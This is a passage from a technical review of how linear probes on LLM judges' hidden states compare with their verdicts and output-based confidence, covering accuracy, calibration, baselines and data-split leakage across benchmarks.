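| 3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 |

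The €75 answer scores higher in every layer when it is placed second. This is position bias, and averaging over the two orders cancels it. The last layer still favours the €80 answer after averaging, so averaging alone would leave the wrong verdict in place. A probe with weights of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, or a probability of 0.72 for the €75 answer, which contradicts the verdict.

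The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For a judge with 40 layers it has 41 parameters. A second version skips the lens, compresses the hidden state to 48 principal components and fits 49 parameters. (The notation suggests that it first takes the difference between the states for the two orders, which would remove shared content much as a contrast pair does.)

Mukherjee and Sitaram define confidence as the distance of the probe's output from 0.5, which is 0.22 in this example. This is confidence in the probe's own choice, while the probe gives the judge's verdict, the €80 answer, a probability of 0.28. Their written algorithm uses one symbol for two thresholds. One of these is 0.75, which this confidence can never reach because its maximum is 0.5, so a developer has to choose the confidence cut-off separately.

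An evaluation that presents the replies in only one order can give a very misleading accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier result for a small network that picks the preferred reply from a model's hidden states. The original test always put the preferred reply first, and the network scored 94.9%. It scored 19.2% when the preferred reply came second, and 64.7% when both orders were averaged.

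### Accuracy over 50 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested both versions on 50 open judges and eight benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks are new here: PKU-SafeRLHF, which asks for the safer answer, and HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between more and less helpful or harmless replies. Accuracies are averages over the judges:

| Benchmark | Raw verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
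|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
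| Mean | 57.7% | 62.5% | 69.4% | 72.1% |

The lens probe beats the raw verdict by 11.7 percentage points on average, but order averaging alone gains 4.8 of those points and needs no labels. Most of the remaining gain comes from two benchmarks. The lens probe beats the order-averaged verdict by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, but by an average of only 1.5 on the other six.

On LLMBar, the order-averaged verdicts are worse than guessing because polished writing misleads the judges. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%, better than the lens probe, so much of the probe's success could come from length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed length and eight other surface features, the residual-stream probe still reached 68.6%.

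Each probe was also trained on labels from the benchmark it was tested on, while the judges' verdicts used no labels. The judges apparently wrote no reasoning, since the reported compute for a raw verdict is a single pass through the model. That probably explains why their verdicts on JudgeBench, which contains hard problems, are close to chance. The table therefore doesn't show that a preference probe would improve on a judge that reasons before it decides.

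Among the 50 judges, the one with the most accurate probe differed from the one with the most accurate verdicts on seven of the eight benchmarks. The probes helped weak judges most. They raised the accuracy of the weakest quarter from 50% to 65%, which narrowed its gap with the strongest quarter from 17 percentage points to 8.

### The same 256 labels for every method

A fairer comparison gives the alternatives the same labels as the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 256 labelled pairs, six judges and four benchmarks. The lens probe averaged 68.2%, against 61.7% for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position, 60.0% for order averaging, 58.1% for a majority vote over five samples and 56.8% for the raw verdict. The probe beat each alternative by 17 to 21 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but was 1 to 5 points behind on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

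The sampling result is weak evidence about judges that reason, because samples of full reasoning can differ in substance. When a judge answers with one token, all five samples are drawn from the same two probabilities, so the majority will usually be the token that was already more likely.

LoRA made better use of the labels than the probe did, in a separate test with four judges:

| | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
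|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Lens probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| LoRA | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

This is some evidence against Maiya and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning needs far more labels than a probe, but their probe could use every entry of the hidden state, while this one received only one number per layer.

Full fine-tuning made the judge less accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained all 23.6 billion parameters of Mistral Small on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 other pairs. The original judge was right on 70.0%, the fine-tuned judge on 65.9% and the lens probe on 75.3%. Most of the drop came from safety comparisons, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 56.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram used default settings and say that a better-tuned run might avoid the drop. LoRA beat the probe in one test and the probe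 beat fine-tuning in the others, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to choose a probe over fine-tuning. But a probe leaves the judge unchanged, so the original verdict remains available for comparison.

### Subjective tasks

*JudgeBreak* extends the comparison to 95 settings, including creative writing, summarization, safety and ten languages. It compares probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B with several reward models and a GPT-5.4 judge given a plain prompt. The probes averaged 78.1%, and the best competitor averaged 70.1%. The probes won only 43 of the 95 settings, so their average lead must come from large wins in some of them. Choosing the layer by cross-validation added 8 points on average, about as much as the lead itself.

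The most striking result is on creative writing with expert labels, where probes were right 96% of the time and reward models only 11% to 15%. Reversing the choices of a model that is right 13% of the time would make it right 87% of the time, and a few labels are enough to show that its choices should be reversed. Much of the 80-point gap therefore comes from the probes' access to the experts' labels, which the reward models didn't have. An optimized prompt also narrowed the gap between GPT-5.4 and the probes on some tasks.

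Labels helped much less where annotators disagreed. On data about cultural differences and on creativity judgments from Chatbot Arena, no method scored above about 57%.

### Probing answers one at a time

A judge can also rate each answer separately, which rules out position bias. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) found that these ratings cluster near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42%.

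They tried three finer-grained signals. One averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. Another asks whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes". The third is a probe on the hidden state at the position where the rating would appear. The judge's preferred answer is then the one with the higher value. Average accuracies over ten sets of pairs were:

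| Judge | Rating from 1 to 10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, didn't follow the prompts for the two probability methods, but the probe still worked. With Phi-4, the weighted rating did as well as the probe and needed no labels. Probes were less useful for predicting the size of a rating, and their scores for Phi-4 had an average correlation of 0.46 with reference ratings, compared with 0.59 for the plain ratings.

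Girrbach and colleagues also found an easy way to get training data. They labelled answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad, without checking individual pairs. Probes trained this way came within a point of those trained on an existing preference dataset. The risk is that the probe learns to recognize the stronger models' style.

Mukherjee and Sitaram saw no benefit from probing single answers on two benchmarks of Indian-language texts. The judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 and 0.013), and the probes' scores had almost none either. This is weak evidence against probing single answers in general, because neither method worked on these benchmarks and each had only 80 human scores.

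Separate reading does limit what a linear probe can express. If h_A and h_B come from texts that each contain one answer, then

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B,

which is just a score for each answer and a subtraction. Such a probe can't represent a preference that depends on how the two answers relate. Kirin tested whether this matters, using HH-RLHF and a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A small nonlinear network that combined both replies chose correctly in 65.6% of pairs, and one that scored them separately in 64.9%, a difference too small to settle the question. Contrast pairs don't have this restriction. Both of their hidden states come from texts that contain both answers, so the model can compare the answers before the probe is applied.

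### Whether to overrule the judge

A developer with a preference probe can use its choice in place of the verdict, or keep the verdict and use the probe only to estimate how likely it is to be right. With two answers and no ties, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share D of comparisons and the probe is right in a share r of those, then

probe accuracy − verdict accuracy = D(2r − 1).

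Replacing the judge's verdict with the probe's improves accuracy only if r, the share of disagreements in which the probe is right, is above one half, that is, only if the probe is more accurate overall. On LLMBar, the residual-stream probe is 39 percentage points more accurate than the order-averaged verdict, so the two disagree on at least 39% of pairs, and the probe is usually right when they do. On JudgeBench, the difference is 0.3 points. The probe is right in about half of the disagreements there, so replacing the verdict gains almost nothing.

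Even when replacing the judge's verdict with the probe's prediction isn't worthwhile, disagreement between them can be a useful warning. Suppose the probe and the verdict are each right 80% of the time and disagree on 20% of comparisons. The verdict is then right in only half of the disagreements, but in 87.5% of the remaining cases. A developer could send the disagreements to a person.

This use requires the probability the probe assigns to the judge's verdict, rather than the probe's confidence in its own choice. *Legible Failures* (2026) shows the difference in tasks where a model has to recall which items in its prompt belong together. The probe was often right when the model was wrong, so high probe confidence was a poor sign that the output was correct. Making the confidence negative whenever the probe and the output disagreed gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.95 across eight models. With only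 two options, this signed score ranks verdicts in the same order as the probe's probability for the judge's choice.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses one probe to predict the model's answer and another to predict the true answer, and flags an error when the two predictions differ. Its detectors, which also include probes trained directly on correctness, reach 80% to 90% accuracy in later layers. Comparing two predictions also avoids the "exclusive or" problem that limits a linear correctness probe, because the comparison is nonlinear. With a judge, one of the two predictions is the verdict itself.

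Before replacing a judge's verdicts with a probe's, a developer should check whether a simpler correction would work. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) studied models that verify answers and found that correcting the cut-off applied to the output margin recovered most of the probe's advantage. In a pairwise judge, a constant shift towards one position is the same kind of error, and order averaging removes it, so the order-averaged verdict is the right baseline for a probe. On LLMBar, no such correction comes close to matching the probe, since even reversing every order-averaged verdict would give only 54.4% accuracy.

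Probes have the clearest advantage when a model is confidently wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while output-based signals scored 0.44 to 0.64. The two were about equally good on three ordinary question sets. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes often look better because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers, though they are not right more often when they are confident. Such a probe is more useful for scoring verdicts than for replacing them. The paper also reports cases where probes and outputs did well on different questions, and combining them in those cases was more accurate than using either alone.

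Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest replacing the order-averaged verdict with the probe's choice only if a classifier given just the answers' lengths can predict at least 75% of the labels. They derived that threshold from the same eight benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on others. Where the condition held, the probe's choices also made better training data than the verdicts. A small model trained on the probe's choices favoured the better answer in 78.7% of the LLMBar test pairs, compared with fewer than half after training on the verdicts. On RewardBench 2, the gain was less than three points.

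## How probes compare with output-based confidence

In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, probes were much better calibrated than confidence taken from the judge's outputs, but only slightly better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. Much of the calibration gap is probably because each probe learned from 4,000 labels, while the output-based methods used none.

### Calibration on held-out comparisons

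The main calibration test uses PPE comparisons that were not in the probes' training data. Each cell shows the weighted Kuiper statistic followed by the ECE, and lower is better for both. "Majority" is majority voting over ten runs.

| Judge | Correctness: verbalized | Correctness: majority | Correctness: probe | Preference: verbalized | Preference: majority | Preference: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
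| Llama 8B | 0.182 / 0.174 | 0.159 / 0.154 | 0.047 / 0.075 | 0.173 / 0.166 | 0.150 / 0.143 | 0.062 / 0.093 |
| J1-Llama 8B | 0.219 / 0.213 | 0.279 / 0.261 | 0.047 / 0.069 | 0.192 / 0.188 | 0.323 / 0.310 | 0.051 / 0.066 |
| Llama 70B | 0.135 / 0.131 | 0.215 / 0.202 | 0.017 / 0.025 | 0.123 / 0.121 | 0.234 / 0.223 | 0.040 / 0.047 |
| J1-Llama 70B | 0.076 / 0.074 | 0.138 / 0.128 | 0.017 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.120 | 0.211 / 0.197 | 0.034 / 0.039 |
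| Qwen 32B | 0.107 / 0.108 | 0.125 / 0.137 | 0.020 / 0.028 | 0.196 / 0.194 | 0.038 / 0.065 | 0.066 / 0.077 |
| J1-Qwen 32B | 0.103 / 0.105 | 0.085 / 0.109 | 0.029 / 0.039 | 0.195 / 0.195 | 0.050 / 0.069 | 0.056 / 0.072 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.146 / 0.152 | 0.099 / 0.103 | 0.069 / 0.119 | 0.227 / 0.223 | 0.206 / 0.193 | 0.146 / 0.171 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.193 / 0.160 | 0.320 / 0.294 | 0.064 / 0.068 | 0.118 / 0.089 | 0.351 / 0.325 | 0.043 / 0.058 |

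For Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, the probe scores 0.017 / 0.025, against 0.135 / 0.131 for verbalized confidence. The probe has the better Kuiper statistic in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. The exceptions are the two Qwen judges on PPE Preference, where majority voting does better on both scores but requires ten runs per comparison.

The two mixture-of-experts judges gave different results. Llama 4 Scout is right only slightly more than half the time, yet its repeated runs usually agree, so the confidence from majority voting is off by about 0.3 and the probe is much better calibrated. GPT-OSS-20B has the worst-calibrated probe of all eight judges. Majority voting has a lower ECE than its probe in four of the five subjects in PPE Correctness. The probe has a lower ECE on coding, by 0.05 to 0.30.

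Some of these figures are doubtful. For both Qwen judges and both mixture-of-experts judges, the probe has the same scores on all of PPE Correctness as on the MMLU-Pro questions alone, which looks like a copying error. Even if it is one, the probe's true overall ECE can't exceed its average ECE across subjects. With the five subjects weighted equally, that average is about 0.05 for the Qwen judges and 0.07 for Llama 4 Scout, still far below the ECE of verbalized confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B it is 0.10, level with majority voting. Llama 8B's overall ECE of 0.075 is higher than its ECE in any single subject, which is impossible if one set of predictions produced all the figures.

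The majority-voting results for the Qwen judges are also suspicious. If a share s of the runs on one comparison give the right verdict, the gap between the majority's confidence and the outcome is at most 1 − s. When the majority is right, its confidence is s and the outcome is 1. When it is wrong, its confidence is at most 1 − s and the outcome is 0. The ECE of majority voting therefore can't exceed the error rate of the individual runs. Qwen 32B is wrong on only 4.4% of the mathematics pairs when it also states its confidence, but majority voting has an ECE of 0.29 on them. At least 29% of the sampled runs must have failed to give the right verdict, perhaps because many outputs contained no readable verdict. For these judges, the probe may have been compared with a faulty baseline.

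### Discrimination on JudgeBench

Radharapu and colleagues report AUROC only on JudgeBench, which was not used to train any of the probes. The table includes four of the ten other signals they tested. Token probability is the probability the judge gave to the tokens it wrote. The energy score uses the raw scores for all possible tokens, before the softmax. Semantic entropy normally measures how much several sampled outputs differ in meaning.

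| Judge | Token probability | Energy | Verbalized | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.480 | 0.468 | 0.547 | 0.524 |
| J1-Llama 8B | 0.507 | 0.533 | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| J1-Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.712 |
| J1-Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.493 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.691 |
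| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.435 | 0.715 | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.620 |

The probe's AUROC ranges from 0.52 to 0.71. It beats verbalized confidence on six of the seven judges, by 0.002 to 0.056, and loses to semantic entropy on Llama 8B. On GPT-OSS-20B, six other signals beat it, including the energy score and two versions of a method that tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The energy score is no better than guessing on several other judges, so it isn't a safe replacement.

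Most of these differences are too small to trust. With 620 pairs, a single AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.023. The 0.524 for Llama 8B is only about one standard error above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a lead of 0.002 is not evidence of a real difference.

For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, the probe had an ECE of 0.077, compared with 0.145 for verbalized confidence, but both had an AUROC of 0.58. The probe's confidences were closer to the judge's actual accuracy, but they were no better at distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones.

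### How far the base rate explains the calibration

A developer with the probe's training labels could ignore the hidden states and use the judge's average accuracy as the confidence for every verdict. Llama 70B is right on 65.4% of PPE Correctness and 66.0% of PPE Preference, so this constant confidence would be 0.657. Its ECE would be about 0.003 on each part, apart from a little sampling noise, while the probe's is 0.025 on one and 0.047 on the other.

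By the same calculation, the constant has a lower ECE than the probe in 13 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. The exceptions are Qwen 32B, J1-Qwen 32B and J1-Llama 70B on PPE Correctness. A low ECE on a random split is therefore very weak evidence that a probe has learned anything from individual comparisons.

The results by subject are better evidence, because a constant can't adapt to the subject. For Qwen 32B, the constant is 0.72, and the ECEs are:

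| Subject | Judge's accuracy | Constant | Verbalized | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 72% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 68% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 67% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 96% | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

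The probe averages 0.05 over the five subjects, and the constant averages 0.09. The probe also does better than the constant on this average for five of the other seven judges, but it does worse for Llama 8B and Llama 4 Scout, whose accuracy varies least between subjects.

So most of these probes respond to something in the comparison, but that could be just the subject, because a lookup table of the judge's accuracy in each subject would be almost perfectly calibrated on this test.

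### Baselines fitted to the same labels

In a fair test, the output-based methods would get the same labels as the probe. One simple way to use them is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, to turn a raw confidence c into

c′ = σ(α log(c/(1 − c)) + β).

With α = 0.5 and β = −0.6, for example, a verbalized confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.52. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits whatever non-decreasing step function best matches the labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found Platt scaling the most robust default for combined judge scores, because isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values. Verbalized confidence and votes among ten runs also often take only a few distinct values.

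A rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can greatly improve calibration but can't improve AUROC. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) applied 17 calibration methods to the scores of LLM judges. Fourteen of them significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 before and after. Radharapu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling, in their AUROC comparison, where it changed the results for token probability by at most 0.014. They left it out of the calibration tests, where it could have made a substantial difference.

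The closest thing to a fair calibration test comes from question answering. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before they tried. The correct value for each question was the share of right answers in 100 attempts. The comparison included a linear probe, verbalized confidence, and the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it could answer. Isotonic regression then rescaled the last two using labelled training questions. Averaged over seven datasets, the mean squared errors (lower is better) were:

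| Model | Verbalized, raw | Verbalized, rescaled | "Yes" probability, rescaled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.184 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.073 |

Rescaling verbalized confidence closed 78% of the gap between it and the probe for Olmo and 87% for Qwen. The probes still did better on both models, but a comparison with raw verbalized confidence would have made their advantage look several times larger. For GPT-OSS-20B, rescaled verbalized confidence beat the probe on six datasets and tied on the seventh.

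A fitted baseline can also compete on discrimination. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote each of their physics problems in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and also mentions the laboratory's floor area, which changes between versions. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B had to predict whether such a change would noticeably lower the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so its target was sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than correctness.

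Mishra and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier fitted to the same labels but based on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. On 135 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760 and the entropy baseline 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so there was no clear difference between them. The probe's lead over a classifier based on the words of the problem was larger, at 0.11. The probe had a better Brier score than the entropy baseline (0.204 against 0.214) but a worse ECE (0.104 against 0.091). The comparison with entropy slightly favoured the probe, because its layer was the best of 28 on the same problems.

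A test would need about 1,400 problems, roughly eleven times as many, for the interval around a gap of 0.033 to exclude zero. PPE has more than enough unused comparisons for a test of that size on judges, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Why the baseline should include the verdict

Some reported gaps in discrimination are much larger than those on JudgeBench. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had two models write programs and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct. It compared a linear probe that predicted whether this verdict was right with a baseline, the probability of the verdict token. The setting is similar to that of a correctness probe for a pairwise judge, except that the models judged one program at a time.

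In the table, "verdict alone" is an additional baseline calculated from the paper's pass and acceptance rates. It ranks every "Yes" above every "No", or the reverse if that gives a higher AUROC, without using the probabilities. All figures are AUROCs on problems from the same source as the training data. The figures for each judge's last test set are averages of separate results for Python, C++ and Java.

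| Judge | Test set | Token probability | Verdict alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | LiveCodeBench | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | BigCodeBench | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Three languages | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BigCodeBench | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Three languages | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

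The largest gap is on LiveCodeBench, where the probe for GPT-OSS-20B scores 0.83 and token probability scores 0.57. But GPT-OSS-20B rejected many correct programs, so its "Yes" was right about 89% of the time and its "No" only about 27%. A confidence estimate based only on the verdict and these two rates could reach 0.81 without using hidden states. The verdict explains less of the gap on the three language sets, where the probes still lead by 0.14 and 0.08. A baseline that combined the verdict with the token probability might narrow those leads further.

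Pairwise judges can have the same weakness. If a judge tends to choose whichever answer comes second, its rare choices of the first answer are probably more reliable. Unlike a single Platt curve for all verdicts, a probe can learn this from the labels. A fair baseline would fit a separate curve for each verdict.

### Accuracy among the most confident verdicts

Radharapu and colleagues also compare the accuracy of verdicts above various confidence thresholds. The verdicts with the highest probe confidence were more accurate than those with the highest confidence stated by the judge, but there were fewer of them. They consider this trade-off useful where a false positive would be harmful, as in medical or legal advice.

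Comparing two signals at the same threshold can be misleading, because lower confidences alone can mean that fewer verdicts are kept and more of those are right. For the ten verdicts used to introduce the scores, estimator C keeps seven at a threshold of 0.6, and six of those are right. After subtracting 0.2 from all its confidences, the same threshold keeps four, and all four are right. Accuracy on the kept verdicts rises from 86% to 100%, although their ranking hasn't changed. It is fairer to compare the two signals when both keep the same number of verdicts.

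Mukherjee and Sitaram compared their lens probe with the judge's verdict margin by averaging accuracy, rather than risk, along the coverage curve, so a larger area under the curve is better. The probe's choice replaces the judge's verdict in this test, so the probe can score higher by choosing the better answer more often or by ranking its choices more accurately by confidence.

The last two columns separate these effects by subtracting the accuracy on all pairs from the area. The verdict margin values in these columns are based on the assumption that the verdicts were order-averaged. All figures are averages over 50 judges.

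| Benchmark | Area, probe | Area, margin | Gain from ranking, probe | Gain from ranking, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.822 | 0.431 | +0.064 | −0.025 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.921 | 0.744 | +0.081 | +0.060 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.939 | 0.876 | +0.071 | +0.061 |
| MT-Bench | 0.823 | 0.780 | +0.084 | +0.083 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.697 | 0.677 | +0.075 | +0.069 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.671 | 0.667 | +0.048 | +0.051 |
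| JudgeBench | 0.555 | 0.567 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.592 | 0.622 | +0.029 | +0.040 |

On LLMBar, the probe beats the verdict margin for every judge. The margin is misleading there because the judges are more often wrong when they are more confident. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe brings no improvement, and on HH-RLHF it beats the margin for only 22% of the judges.

Outside LLMBar, the probe and output-based confidence gain almost the same amount from ranking judgments by confidence, with a difference of at most 0.021. The probe's large lead on RewardBench 2 comes mainly from choosing the right answer more often, so the probe would be much less useful to a developer who wants to keep the judge's verdicts and only needs to know which ones to check.

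The benchmark also determines how much human work such a system saves. When Mukherjee and Sitaram required at least 90% accuracy on the comparisons decided automatically, the system could decide all of RewardBench 2 and 88% of the easy RewardBench pairs. It sent every comparison in the hard subjective datasets to a person.

### Judge runs, stored vectors and labels

| Method | Judge runs per comparison | Hidden states read | Labels |
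|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | none | none, or some for rescaling |
| Order averaging | 2 | none | none, or some for rescaling |
| Sampled agreement | 5 to 10 | none | none, or some for rescaling |
| Correctness probe | 1 | one | 4,000 |
| Lens preference probe | 2 | one per layer in each run | 256 to 3,349 |

Radharapu and colleagues report a tenfold saving over sampled agreement with ten runs per comparison. Collecting 4,000 training examples takes 4,000 judge runs, and the probe then saves nine runs per comparison, so it makes up for those runs after about 450 new comparisons. The probe saves almost nothing over verbalized confidence, which also needs only one run. Verbalized confidence has a lower ECE than majority voting in 10 of the 16 combinations of judge and PPE dataset.

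A probe that reads one token needs little storage. A hidden state from Llama 8B takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and the whole training set fits in 33 megabytes. Some other methods keep the hidden states of every token at every layer, which would take up about 262 megabytes for a judgment of 1,000 tokens. The trained probes themselves take up even less space. Mukherjee and Sitaram's lens probe for a 24-billion-parameter judge takes up 164 bytes, compared with 94 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy of that judge.

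The main remaining expense is labels, especially for chat comparisons, which have no answer key. Platt scaling should need far fewer labels than a linear probe because it fits only two parameters, compared with 4,097 for a probe on Llama 8B. It also works with commercial judges that return only text. A developer who has already collected labels for a probe can use them to rescale the judge's verbalized confidence at almost no extra cost, then compare the two to see how much the hidden states add.

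## Data splits and transfer to new benchmarks and judges

A developer trains a probe on labelled comparisons to use it on unlabelled ones, which may involve new questions, a new kind of task or a new judge. How well a test score predicts performance on the unlabelled comparisons depends on how much the test data share with the training data.

### Four kinds of split

| Split | What is new in the test data | What they still share with the training data |
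|---|---|---|
| Random items | the pair of answers | questions, kinds of task, judge |
| Grouped by question | the questions | kinds of task, judge |
| Held-out benchmark | the tasks and usually the models that wrote the answers | judge |
| Held-out judge | the hidden states | often the comparisons themselves |

A random split shows only that the probe works on new examples from the same dataset. Suppose a dataset contains several comparisons about the coat, each pairing the correct €75 with a different wrong answer. A random split will probably put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. If the judge gets one of these comparisons wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too, so a probe that recognizes the coat question can predict the errors without detecting any doubt. Grouping by question prevents this by keeping all the comparisons about the coat in either the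 training data or the test data.

A held-out benchmark also changes the difficulty of the questions and the style of the answers, which is closer to what happens when a developer uses the judge for a new task. A held-out judge is a hard test because its hidden states use different coordinates, but the test is easier if the probe was trained on the same comparisons using other judges' hidden states.

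### How much of PPE crosses a random split

Radharapu and colleagues average their results over three random splits of PPE and don't report grouping the data by question. In PPE Correctness, Frick and colleagues drew the pairs in groups of five that share a question. If the 2,000 training pairs are a random draw from all 12,700, each pair has a 15.7% chance of being in the training data. The chance that at least one of a test pair's four siblings is there is

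1 − (1 − 0.157)⁴ ≈ 0.50.

About half of the test pairs therefore share a question with a training pair. The true share is probably higher, because Frick and colleagues sampled questions for four models from the same five benchmarks and must have drawn some questions more than once. The chat data have a milder version of this problem, because many people voted more than once and their preferences must appear in both the training and test sets.

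Radharapu and colleagues found almost no variation between their three splits, but that doesn't rule out a leak between training and test data, since all three splits would have about the same overlap. Nobody has measured how much this overlap helps the probe. With thousands of weights and only 4,000 training examples, a probe could learn features of individual questions, so its results on PPE are best treated as an upper limit on how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

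### Why one result fell from 84.5% to about 61%

A leak can be much worse when both orders of a pair are in the data. Kirin studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Each pair was one conversation with two possible final replies, one of which a person had preferred. The linear probe took as input the difference d between the hidden states for the two replies. The first version of the paper reported that the probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time.

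Each pair had produced two rows of data: d, with the preferred reply first, and −d, with the preferred reply second. Kirin had split the rows at random instead of the pairs, so many test rows were mirror images of training rows. The probe has no constant term, which means that

w·(−d) = −(w·d).

When the probe classified a training row correctly, it always classified the mirror image correctly too. Suppose 80% of test rows have their mirror image in the training data, and a probe fits 95% of its training rows but guesses at random on new pairs. It would score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% without having learned anything general about preference.

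The same mistake made another probe look worse than guessing. That probe labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training data. The partner shared the conversation but had the opposite label, so the probe tended to mislabel the test reply. Its accuracy was only 21.75%, but rose to 54.9% when both replies in each pair were kept in the same split.

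Kirin's first correction put the accuracy too low. With the data split by pair, the difference probe scored 56.5%, but the software had cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs ended up with identical inputs (34 of them had identical full texts too) and a score of exactly zero, which counted as an error. Keeping the end of each conversation and counting ties as half right raised the accuracy to 60.6%. That probe read the states from all four passes through the layers. The original 84.5% came from the last pass alone, for which the corrected accuracy is 61.5%.

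The corrected result is still better than chance and than a classifier based on the length of the replies and the size of their hidden states, which scored 52.9%. It is also closer to the 55% to 56% that Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged over 50 judges on the same dataset, HH-RLHF. Their method combines the two answer orders into one row per pair, so it can't have the mirror-image leak, but they don't report grouping the pairs by request.

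Kirin recommends splitting the data by pair and checking that no pair appears on both sides of the split. For data such as PPE, a developer should do the same with questions.

### Choices made on the test data

A probe can also gain an unfair advantage if researchers use test scores to choose its layer or loss function, even if it was not trained on any test comparisons. Suppose that 30 layers are equally informative and that each AUROC has a standard error of 0.023, as on JudgeBench. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 measured AUROCs would exceed the true value by about 0.05 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but several differences between methods on JudgeBench are also smaller than 0.05.

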